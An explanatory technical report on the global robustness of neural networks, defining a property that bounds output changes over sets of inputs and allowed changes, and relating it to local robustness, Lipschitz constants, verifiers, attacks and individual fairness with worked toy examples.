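# Global robustness of neural networks: bounded input changes and individual fairness as one property

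## Why is it not enough to test a network on single inputs?

A neural network is globally robust if its output stays nearly the same for every input in a chosen set under every permitted change. This property covers stability against noise and manipulation, where the permitted changes are small shifts in the input, and a form of fairness, where they are changes to a person's age or gender. Both interest computer scientists who work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically what a program will do. But most of their results so far concern how a network behaves around one given input, which is a weaker property.

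### What a network computes

A feed-forward neural network is a function f that turns a list of numbers, the input x, into another list, the output. The entries of x are called features, such as a loan applicant's income and the sum requested, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The numbers pass through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants, and after that the network is a fixed function with many pieces.

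Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work with a toy network that fits on one line. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At (0.5, 0.5) the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. At (0.8, 0.2) they give 1 and 0.6, so the output is 1.6.

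A network with a single output can estimate a quantity such as a price. A classifier has one output score per class (the usual name for these scores is logits), and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Often a final step, the softmax function, converts the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a credit network gives "will repay" a score of 2 and "will default" a score of 1. Since exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, softmax converts these scores to about 0.73 and 0.27, and the network predicts "will repay". *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls the predicted class's softmax value, here 0.73, the network's confidence. The softmax formula does not ensure that predictions with confidence 0.73 are correct 73% of the time.

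### Small changes and local robustness

To call a change "small", we need a way to measure it. The two common measures are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. For example, the change Δx = (0.3, −0.4) has an ℓ2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. The inputs within a distance δ of x form a "ball" around x, which in two dimensions is a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. Work on images mostly uses ℓ∞, where a radius of 2/255 means that each colour value, on its usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2.

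Changes of that size can cause errors. An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from a natural one but that the network gets wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes how a change to an image too slight for a person to see can fool a network that classified the original correctly. In lending, *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who adjust what they report about themselves to get a better decision, so it restricts the changes to features that an applicant can alter.

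Local robustness rules such examples out around one input. A classifier f is locally robust at x, with radius δ, if

class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ.

Most papers write ε for this radius. This report uses δ instead, because ε is needed for the change in output when a network's output is numerical. The condition is then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in the ball.

### Searching for a violation and proving that none exists

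The ball contains infinitely many points (ignoring the finite precision of computers), so nobody can try them all. Two kinds of program deal with this in opposite ways.

An attack searches for a violation. Suppose the toy network starts at the input (0, 0), where its output is 0, and the input may change to any point in the unit square. A search might try (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1, and then (1, 0), where it is 2. The worst output change is therefore at least 2. More searching can raise this lower bound, but it can never show that no larger change exists.

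A verifier tries to prove an upper bound. In the unit square, the toy network's first unit cannot exceed 2 and its second cannot exceed 1, so the output cannot exceed 3. This method is crude, but its bound holds for every point in the square. Athavale and colleagues' more elaborate analysis of the same network also gives an output range of 0 to 3. The true maximum is 2. Adding the separate maxima overestimates it because the first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, while the second reaches 1 only when x₂ = 0.

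For this network, the lower bound is 2 and the upper bound is 3. If the permitted output change ε is 3.5, the verifier has proved the property. If ε is 1.5, the attack has refuted it, with (1, 0) as the counterexample. If ε is 2.5, neither result shows whether the property holds, although it does.

One way to close the gap between the bounds is to split the problem into cases. The toy network is 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂, and x₁ + x₂ where x₁ ≤ x₂. Neither exceeds 2 in the square, so the upper bound drops to 2 and equals the lower bound. However, each ReLU unit can double the number of cases. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explain in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that modern verifiers that split in this way have a worst-case running time that grows exponentially, and that their users impose time limits. In practice, a verifier can therefore return three results: proved,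 refuted by a counterexample, or inconclusive.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point near x and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error. If a step leaves the permitted set, PGD moves the point back into it. Each update is x′ ← Π(x′ + α·sign(∇L)), where L is the error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π moves the point back into the set when needed.

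Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar error values, which suggests that PGD rarely misses much, though they granted that isolated, much worse points could exist. People can also build networks where PGD struggles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems with counterexamples planted to be hard for PGD to find. In the credit-scoring experiments of Niewzwaag and colleagues, training a model against one gradient-based attack helped against other gradient-based attacks but only weakly against random corruption of the data. When a network survives an attack, it seems unwise to conclude much beyond its resistance to that attack.

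A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as returning "true" for every true property. By that definition, an attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, but it proves nothing because it is not sound. For sound verifiers the two definitions nearly coincide, because if a sound verifier confirms every true property, any property it fails to confirm must be false. If a sound verifier is incomplete, its failure to prove a property leaves open whether the property is true.

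Open questions of this kind are common. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier in the competition, ran 60,000 local checks on them with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. The worst of the six classifies 85.37% of its test images correctly. The verifier certified 60.28% of the images as both correct and locally robust at δ = 2/255, and timed out on another 14.33%, so the true share is between 60.28% and 74.61%. For the competition, the organisers drew 60 checks from this pool and deliberately over-represented hard ones. The best tool proved 27, refuted 11 and left 22 undecided.

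Tools that claim to be sound can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track of that competition returned at least one wrong result or claimed a violation without giving a valid counterexample (α,β-CROWN did so once). Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier certification programs were unsound in ways that an adversary could exploit. A deeper problem is that proofs usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Szász and colleagues point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They used such differences to build networks that misbehave only in a particular computing environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

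### What a certificate for one input leaves out

Even if all of that were fixed, and a fast, sound and complete verifier could decide whether a network is robust around any given input, the results would cover only the inputs that someone chose to check.

A lender's network might judge loan applicants on ten features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For one applicant, a verifier proves that changing any or all of the features by up to 0.05 each does not alter the decision. The certified region is a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1, which fills 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, of the space of possible applicants. Certifying a thousand applicants covers at most one ten-millionth of that space. The next person to apply almost certainly falls outside every certified region, so the proofs don't show whether a small change would alter that person's decision.

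A network can also be robust in one region but not in another. Suppose we use an ℓ2 radius of δ = 0.1 for the toy network and allow its output to change by at most ε = 0.15. Around (0.2, 0.8), the network equals x₁ + x₂ and its output can change by at most about 0.141, so the robustness certificate is valid. Around (0.8, 0.2), the network equals 2x₁ and its output can change by 0.2, which is more than ε allows. Checking only the first point would miss this failure.

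The arithmetic is far more extreme for images, but it overstates the problem. A 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 features, and nearly every point in that space is static that no camera will ever produce, so leaving it uncertified is harmless. Nobody can write down which images do matter, though. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the relevant balls have no formal description, so people use the balls around the images in a test set instead. A certificate for one photograph of a cat at 2/255 does not cover the same cat a second later, once it has turned its head and hundreds of pixels have changed by more than 2/255.

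Local checks on a test set give statistical information about new inputs. If a verifier certifies 60% of 10,000 images, it should also certify about 60% of new images from the same source. But this rate doesn't guarantee anything about a particular applicant or photograph, and it depends on new inputs resembling the old ones.

The share of inputs on which a network is certified robust can also vary widely between training runs. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, identical except for the random numbers used in training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed any difference in robustness. But on 100 test images at δ = 0.007, the share that a verifier could certify averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across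 the ten networks. Le and Cao then split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6% for digits, but fell as low as 31.1% for photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task was to detect frost. Part of that low figure may be noise, since there were only ten networks and fifty images per half, but it is still a reason to be wary of choosing a network by its local score.

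*Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow, 2019) identifies this reliance on a finite set of examples as the main weakness of robustness verification. It proposes using a generative model, which produces realistic new inputs, to check a much larger and more representative set. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) similarly derives statistical guarantees over a described region of meaningful inputs. Both methods cover inputs well beyond the test set, but statistical guarantees still allow rare failures.

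Local certificates have remained the norm largely because global ones take more computation. According to the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues, local tools can handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for confidence-based global robustness could handle only tens. Still, a lender who wants a proof that covers future applicants needs a statement about all possible applicants, such as the global property P(X, Ω, ε), which bounds the output change by ε for every input in a set X and every change in a set Ω.

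## How is global robustness defined for a set of inputs and a set of allowed changes?

Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *REGLO*, a 2024 paper on repairing trained networks, define the global property in a single line. A network f satisfies P(X, Ω, ε) if

‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X and every Δx in Ω.

The double bars denote a norm, so for a network with one output they mean the absolute difference. If X contained a single input and Ω contained all changes up to size δ, P(X, Ω, ε) would be local robustness for a numerical output. For a larger X, it requires the same bound at every input in X, with the same Ω and ε.

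### What X, Ω and ε control

X is the set of inputs the guarantee covers. A lender might choose a box that includes everyone with an age from 18 to 100, an income from zero to some ceiling, and so on.

Choosing X for images is harder. In an experiment with German traffic signs, Fu and colleagues took the training photographs of one type of sign and defined X by letting each pixel range from the 30th to the 70th percentile of its values in those photographs. A proof for this X covers infinitely many images but probably very few real photographs, because a photograph lies in X only if every one of its pixels falls in the middle 40% of values for its position.

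The set of allowed changes, Ω, determines which differences between two inputs should not matter. If Ω contains all changes of size at most δ, the property is norm-bounded global robustness. If Ω contains all changes that affect only sensitive features, such as age, the property is a form of individual fairness.

Finally, ε sets how much the output may change, in the output's units. An ε of 0.5 is loose for a probability but strict for a house price in dollars.

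Enlarging X or Ω adds pairs of inputs to check and removes none, so it makes the property stronger. Increasing ε relaxes the condition on every pair, so it makes the property weaker. A proof for one box therefore also holds for any box inside it, and a counterexample in one box also refutes the property for any box that contains it.

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a useless network can satisfy it. For example, a network that gives every applicant the same score satisfies P(X, Ω, ε) for every X and Ω, even with ε = 0.

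### The worst-case change

In the unit square, the toy network equals 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ where x₁ ≤ x₂, as the earlier split into cases showed. One formula covers both cases:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂).

Let X be the unit square and let Ω contain the changes that move x₁ by up to 0.1 and leave x₂ alone. Since x₁ and max(x₁, x₂) each change by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. Moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.2) reaches this bound, raising the output from 1.6 to 1.8.

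This largest possible movement is the worst-case change, ε*:

ε* = max ‖f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ over all x in X and Δx in Ω.

The property P(X, Ω, ε) holds exactly when ε* ≤ ε. If X or Ω lacks its boundary points, ε* must be defined as a supremum instead of a maximum. In the example, ε* = 0.2. If Ω allows x₁ to move by 0.2, ε* doubles to 0.4. If X shrinks to the inputs where x₂ exceeds x₁ by at least 0.1, then f is x₁ + x₂ before and after every allowed change, and ε* drops to 0.1.

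People usually can't compute ε* exactly for networks of a practical size, so they bound it from below with an attack and from above with a verifier. Fu and colleagues trained a network on German credit data and allowed only the applicant's age to change. Their attack found a pair of inputs whose outputs differed by 1.31, and their verifier gave an upper bound of 12.5. These bounds are nearly a factor of ten apart, but the lower one is enough to show that the network failed their target of ε = 0.01.

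A verifier that only returns yes or no can also bound the worst case if it is run with several values of ε. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) does this around single inputs of a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Around one input, with input changes of up to 0.018, the program refuted ε = 0.01 in 5 seconds and ε = 0.02 in about two hours, and it proved ε = 0.03 after more than ten hours. The worst case around that input is therefore between 0.02 and 0.03. Values of ε near the true worst case can evidently take much longer to decide than values far from it.

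### Whether the changed input must stay in X

The formula requires x, but not x + Δx, to lie in X. For example, let X be the half of the unit square where x₂ ≥ x₁, and again let x₁ change by up to 0.1. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5) leaves X and raises the output from 1 to 1.2, so ε* is 0.2. If both inputs had to lie in X, ε* would be 0.1.

Katz and colleagues require both inputs to lie in the chosen region. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, achieve the same for boxes by moving any input that leaves the box to the nearest point inside it. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and an applicant's value is 0.95, it can rise by only 0.05. Keeping both inputs in the box seems clearly right when the box contains all possible inputs, because a network should not fail the check over its response to an impossible input, such as a negative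 income.

When X is only a part of the possible inputs, the same rule can leave violations undetected. Katz and colleagues suggest dividing a large region into parts and checking them on separate machines. Suppose a network has one input, and its output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.45 to 0.55 and is flat elsewhere. With δ = 0.1, the inputs 0.45 and 0.55 give a change of 1. If the region is cut at 0.5 and each half is checked separately, the largest change found is 0.5, because 0.45 and 0.55 lie in different halves and neither check covers the pair. Letting the parts overlap by δ would fix this, as would the rule in Fu and colleagues' formula, which requires only one input of each pair to lie in the part being checked.

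Their experiment may not have followed that rule, though. They also checked the credit network separately for four age groups, and the verifier's bound was 6.46 for ages 25 to 54 and 2 for ages 55 to 64. The ratio between these bounds is about 3.2, and so is the ratio between the groups' age spans of 29 and 9 years, as we would expect if the verifier compared people only within the same age group. In that case, passing all four checks would not show how the network treats a 24-year-old compared with an otherwise identical 70-year-old.

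A sensible solution is to use one set, X, for the inputs that need protection and a larger set for all valid inputs. The changed input x + Δx must belong to the larger set.

### Changes that depend on the input

That larger set also helps with categorical features. Networks usually receive a category in one-hot form, with one feature per possible value. The feature for the actual value is 1 and the rest are 0. If an applicant can own a home, rent one or live rent-free, the three codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Going from owning to renting means adding (−1, 1, 0), but adding the same change to the code for living rent-free gives (−1, 1, 1), which is not a valid code.

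So the allowed changes have to depend on the input. We can replace Ω with a set Ω(x) for each input x, or we can keep a fixed Ω that contains the differences between all pairs of codes and ignore any x + Δx that isn't a valid code. From (1, 0, 0), the second option leaves exactly the changes to the other two codes.

Other papers avoid the problem by describing the two inputs directly. Athavale and colleagues use a general condition on x and x′, in which the distance between two values of a categorical feature is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Boetius and Leue replace an input's sensitive feature with each possible value in turn, producing a list of people who differ only in that feature.

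A fixed Ω cannot describe some changes to images. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, discusses a network that detects cars and should give the same answer when the car moves within the picture. The pixel changes that move a red car on a grey road would not move a blue car on a white road. Adding them to the wrong photograph produces a valid array of pixels that shows nothing sensible. The paper therefore also considers a definition that compares descriptions of two scenes, and then the images that those descriptions produce. P(X, Ω, ε) covers only the cases where the difference x′ − x, with a check that x′ is valid if necessary, is enough to decide whether a change is allowed.

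### Scores, probabilities or classes

The output f(x) could be the list of raw scores, the softmax probabilities or the predicted class, and the choice changes what the property means. (The vocabulary doesn't help: Katz and colleagues call the raw value of an output its "confidence".)

Suppose the scores for "will repay" and "will default" go from (2, 1) to (3, 2). Both scores rise by 1, but the probability of repayment stays at 0.73 because softmax depends only on the gap between them. A bound on the change in probabilities therefore doesn't bound the change in scores. However, if each of two scores moves by at most ε, the gap moves by at most 2ε, and the probability moves by at most ε/2 because the softmax curve for two classes has a slope of at most 1/4.

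Limiting how much the probabilities can change does not guarantee that the class stays the same, nor does the reverse hold. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, illustrate this with a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with probability 51%. If a slight change to the image raises this to 91%, the class stays the same, but the network has become far more certain for no good reason. If the change lowers it to 49%, the network classifies the image as a 9, although the probability has hardly changed. If the probabilities may change by at most ε = 0.1, the rise to 91% is a violation and the drop to 49% is acceptable. A rule that the class must not change would instead allow the rise and forbid the drop.

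Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness around a given training input (they use δ and ε the other way round):

- Standard robustness: the output moves by at most ε when the input moves by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: within the same distance δ, the output moves by at most K times the distance that the input has moved.
- Classification robustness: the correct class keeps the highest score.
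- Strong classification robustness: the probability of the correct class stays above a threshold, such as 0.52.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with ε = Kδ. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the threshold is above one half, because then no other class can have a higher probability. Neither of the first two definitions implies either of the last two, or vice versa.

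Their experiments show that a network can meet the standard definition on many images where it fails classification robustness. They trained small networks in various ways and ran a verifier on 200 test images for each, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. One network for recognising clothes, trained with a Lipschitz constraint, had standard robustness on 100% of the images but classification robustness on only 34%. For traffic signs the figures were 97% and 4.5%. The scores could range from −100 to 100, and the standard definition allowed them to change by up to 10, which is more than enough for two close scores to swap order.

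Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one. The clothes network trained directly for standard robustness achieved it on only 65.8% of images, which fits this conclusion. But the Lipschitz constraint used K = 10, so at a distance of 0.1 it allowed the output to move by 1, a tenth of what the standard constraint allowed. This tighter limit, rather than the Lipschitz form, may explain much of the advantage of Lipschitz training.

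They list standard and Lipschitz robustness, but not the two class-based definitions, as desirable across the whole range of realistic inputs. The class-based definitions make sense only in regions that contain no boundary between classes. This is a good reason to start from a numerical output, as P(X, Ω, ε) does. But a lender cares about the decision as well as the score, so a global property for classes needs a different rule near the boundary.

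### Why a counterexample is a pair of inputs

Many requirements on a network concern one run at a time. Athavale and colleagues give the example of requiring every prediction to have a confidence of at least κ. A single input whose prediction has lower confidence is enough to show that the network violates this requirement.

Showing that a network violates P(X, Ω, ε) requires comparing two runs. For example, the toy network returns 1.6 at (0.8, 0.2) and 1.8 at (0.9, 0.2), so these two inputs form a counterexample pair if ε is 0.15. A single run is never enough, because a network that returns the same output for every input could have produced it, and such a network satisfies the property for every X, Ω and ε.

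Boetius and Leue explain that local robustness doesn't need this comparison because we know the output at the fixed input in advance. One further run is then enough to show a violation. Global robustness has no fixed input to compare with.

This distinction arose in computer security before it arose in neural networks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs is permitted. The paper introduces the term hyperproperty for a set of permitted systems. Whether a system is permitted can depend on how its runs relate to each other. One example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance can see. Checking this for one run requires knowing what would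 have happened without the high-clearance commands.

Global robustness is a 2-safety property, meaning that two runs are always enough to prove a violation. This makes it a particularly manageable hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider also consider a limit on the average response time over all runs of a system, which two slow runs are not enough to violate because the other runs may be fast. Boetius and Leue's fairness condition compares one run for each value of the sensitive feature, but two runs are still enough to prove a violation, because if the predicted classes are not all the same, at least two of them must differ.

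A standard construction turns a 2-safety property into an ordinary one. It combines two copies of the network into one larger network, the product network, which takes (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)). One run of the product network contains both runs of the original, so a verifier built for ordinary properties can check whether f(x) and f(x′) ever differ by more than ε.

Fu and colleagues' definition allows outputs to differ by exactly ε, but they describe a counterexample as a pair whose outputs differ by ε or more. To match the definition, a program that checks for robustness should count a pair as a counterexample only if its outputs differ by more than ε.

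### Earlier versions of the definition

The 2017 work on aircraft collision avoidance already included the product network. An earlier paper by the same group, *Reluplex* (2017), presents a verifier for ReLU networks and mentions "global adversarial robustness" near the end. It describes two copies of a network whose inputs differ by at most δ in any feature, and requires each output to differ by at most ε between the copies. The group could prove this only for small networks.

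In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues add a region D that contains both inputs. They wanted a global definition because local robustness has limited coverage and requires a separate δ for each point, since an input near the boundary between two classes can change only slightly before its class changes. The global version needs one δ and one ε for the whole region. It also requires similar scores instead of identical classes, which suits inputs near a boundary. But their program could check global robustness only for networks with a few dozen units, compared with several hundred for local robustness, so they recommended checking individual points but comparing scores as a temporary compromise.

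Seshia and colleagues set out two global formulas in 2018. The first requires that no allowed change to any input leads to an output that an adversary wants, typically any incorrect class. Using this formula requires knowing the correct class for every possible input, which nobody does. The second needs no correct classes. It requires similar outputs for any two inputs whose difference is small and belongs to a set of allowed changes, where the user defines what counts as similar outputs. They also observe that individual fairness resembles robustness with a different notion of similarity between inputs.

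Most of P(X, Ω, ε) therefore already appears in the 2018 paper. Fu and colleagues let Ω determine which changes are allowed, instead of separately requiring the difference to be small, and measure similarity between outputs with a norm and a limit ε. The definition from *Reluplex* is then the case where X contains all inputs and Ω contains every change of at most δ per feature.

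## What does the property say when changes are bounded in size?

Let Ω contain every change of size at most δ in some chosen norm. Then P(X, Ω, ε) becomes

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X and every valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ.

A network that meets this condition is called (δ, ε)-globally robust on X. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness and lists this one alongside others.

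In the toy network f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, both features may move by up to δ at the same time under the ℓ∞ norm. Each term still changes by at most δ, so the output changes by at most 2δ, as it did when only x₁ could move. Moving from (0, 0) to (δ, 0) changes the output by exactly 2δ for any δ up to 1, so ε* = 2δ. The network is therefore (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust but not (0.1, 0.19)-globally robust. For example, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0) differ by 0.1, and their outputs, 1.0 and 1.2, differ by 0.2.

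### The Lipschitz constant

The factor 2 is the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If the network's Lipschitz constant K is known, inputs at most δ apart have outputs at most Kδ apart, so the network is (δ, Kδ)-globally robust for every δ. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, unless it contains attention layers, which language models rely on. Almost any feed-forward network therefore satisfies the property for some ε, so the important question is how small ε is.

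Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on K with little computation. The toy network's first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and an ℓ∞ change of δ can move either by 2δ. The ReLU units never enlarge a change. The last layer adds two numbers, which can double the change again, so the product is 4. The true constant is 2, because x₁ + x₂ moves by 2δ only when both features move by δ in the same direction, which leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged. With the ℓ2 norm, each layer has a constant of √2, and the product, 2, happens to be exact. Brau and colleagues describe the product as typically far too pessimistic.

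A small Lipschitz constant K guarantees the property, but satisfying the property for a single pair (δ, ε) puts no limit on K. Suppose the output of a network with one input zigzags between 0 and 0.1, and each rise or fall happens over an input interval of length 0.001. No two outputs differ by more than 0.1, so the network is (0.2, 0.1)-globally robust. A Lipschitz constant of 0.5 would guarantee this, but the zigzag has a slope of 100. If each interval were ten times shorter, the slope would be 1,000 and the property would still hold. Someone who doesn't care about output changes of up to 0.1 might well prefer the (δ, ε) condition for this reason.

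Fu and colleagues prove that if a counterexample pair exists, then somewhere between its two inputs the network's gradient is larger than ε divided by the diameter of Ω. For a ball of radius δ the diameter is 2δ, but no allowed change is longer than δ, so their proof supports the stronger threshold ε/δ. They note that the converse is false. The zigzag, for example, has steep slopes everywhere but no counterexample for ε = 0.1.

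### From small steps to long distances

The property also limits how much the output can change over distances greater than δ. Take two inputs x and x′ in X that are a distance d apart, and suppose that X is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Divide the line from x to x′ into ⌈d/δ⌉ equal steps, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each step has length at most δ and starts in X, so it changes the output by at most ε. Adding the steps gives

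‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ⌈d/δ⌉ · ε.

In the toy network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are a distance of 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the bound on the difference between their outputs is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is the actual difference, since the outputs are 0 and 2. For the zigzag, with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the bound across the interval from 0 to 1 is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, five times the true maximum difference.

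Since ⌈d/δ⌉ is less than d/δ + 1, the bound is less than (ε/δ)·d + ε. The network therefore behaves much as if it had a Lipschitz constant of ε/δ over long distances, but the extra ε dominates over very short ones, so the bound still allows the zigzag.

Convexity matters because every intermediate point has to be in X. If X consists of applicants under 30 and applicants over 60, and δ corresponds to five years, no chain of permitted steps joins the two groups. The network could then give every younger applicant a score of 0 and every older one a score of 1,000 without violating the property.

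Katz and colleagues wanted a large δ and a small ε, but expected the two to depend on each other. Part of that dependence follows from the step argument. If X is convex, a network that is (δ, ε)-globally robust is also (kδ, kε)-globally robust for every positive integer k.

### Norms, units and the input set

The same δ can describe very different changes, depending on the norm. Adding δ to each of n features is a change of size δ in the ℓ∞ norm but δ√n in the ℓ2 norm. A proof for the ℓ∞ norm therefore also holds for the ℓ2 norm at the same δ, but a proof for the ℓ2 norm holds for the ℓ∞ norm only if δ is divided by √n, which is about 55 for a 32 by 32 colour image.

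In their traffic-sign experiment, Fu and colleagues use δ = 1/255 and ε = 0.5. Their definition allows any p-norm, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and they don't say which they used. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, every colour value can change by one step under ℓ∞, while a single such change reaches the limit under ℓ2. The outputs must be raw scores, because an attack on one network changed them by more than 5, which is impossible for probabilities. With ε = 0.5, the gap between two classes' scores can therefore change by at most 1.

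For tables of data, the units matter as much as the norm. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, study cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Their classifier, a set of weighted logical rules, judges a page on seven features, such as how many background threads it starts and whether it uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code. These features have different scales, so Chen and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation σᵢ before taking the largest:

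d(x, x′) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / σᵢ.

Chen and colleagues set δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, so all features may change at once, each by up to 20% of its standard deviation, and the score may change by at most 0.1. (Their text gives the output limit as 0.01, but their formula gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.) Fu and colleagues apply the property with ε = 0.1 to neural networks trained on the same data. They also report using Chen and colleagues' settings for spam links on Twitter, but they give ε as 10, while the original formula gives 1.5 × 10 = 15, so the two groups' results on that data may not refer to the same property.

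This scaling excludes some changes that an attacker might make. A yes-or-no feature, coded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so switching it is a change of at least 2 standard deviations, or ten times the permitted size. The property therefore does not directly limit how much the score changes when a page stops using WebAssembly. The same δ = 0.2 also permits larger changes if researchers collect a more varied set of pages, because the values of σᵢ are then larger.

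The word "global" can be misleading when X is small. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier for global robustness on several tasks. For aircraft collision avoidance, X is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. For images, X contains only inputs within at most 12/256 of one seed image, and the two inputs being compared may differ by 1/256 to 3/256. The image property is close to local robustness. If a local certificate guaranteed that every input in this X has an output within ε/2 of the seed image's output, no two inputs in X could have outputs more than ε apart.

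### Inputs that mean nothing

A box lets each feature take any value in its range, regardless of the others. The traffic-sign box, which runs from the 30th to the 70th percentile of each pixel, therefore contains images in which neighbouring pixels vary independently. Most of these images would look like an average sign covered in static. Similarly, the cryptojacking property applies to a page whose WebAssembly feature is 0.3, although no such page can exist.

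A violation may not be worth fixing if the inputs look like random noise. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a test on networks that read handwritten digits, which required every prediction of a certain class to have a confidence above some threshold. When the verifier could search all possible images, its counterexamples were often random noise. This requirement concerns single inputs, but a search for counterexample pairs in a box can likewise use any inputs in the box.

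Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) acknowledge in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that their global property, which concerns predicted classes, covers meaningless noise as well as meaningful images. They argue that excluding the noise would require a formal description of meaningful images, which generally doesn't exist, and that a property of all images at least includes the meaningful ones. This is a good defence of a proof, because a proof also applies to the realistic inputs inside the box. A refutation is less informative, because a network may fail on noise and still be stable on every photograph it will receive. Training or repairing a network until it is stable on noise could also reduce accuracy on real inputs for no benefit.

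Another objection is that two inputs can be far apart and mean the same thing, like photographs of a cat before and after it turns its head. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore also analyse changes in brightness and position. Chen and colleagues note that a cryptojacking attacker can rename a hash function, which changes one feature without changing what the page does. They handle this with a separate property that lets such easily changed features take any value. Close inputs can also need different outputs. A lender may have to treat applicants aged 17.9 and 18 differently, which conflicts with a rule that close inputs need close outputs.

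Making the box smaller is the simplest way to exclude unrealistic inputs, but it also excludes more real ones and still lets pixels vary independently. If ten pixels varied independently across photographs, only about one photograph in 10,000 would have all ten between their 30th and 70th percentiles. Real pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so the share would be larger, but an image has thousands of pixels, and any one of them can put it outside the box.

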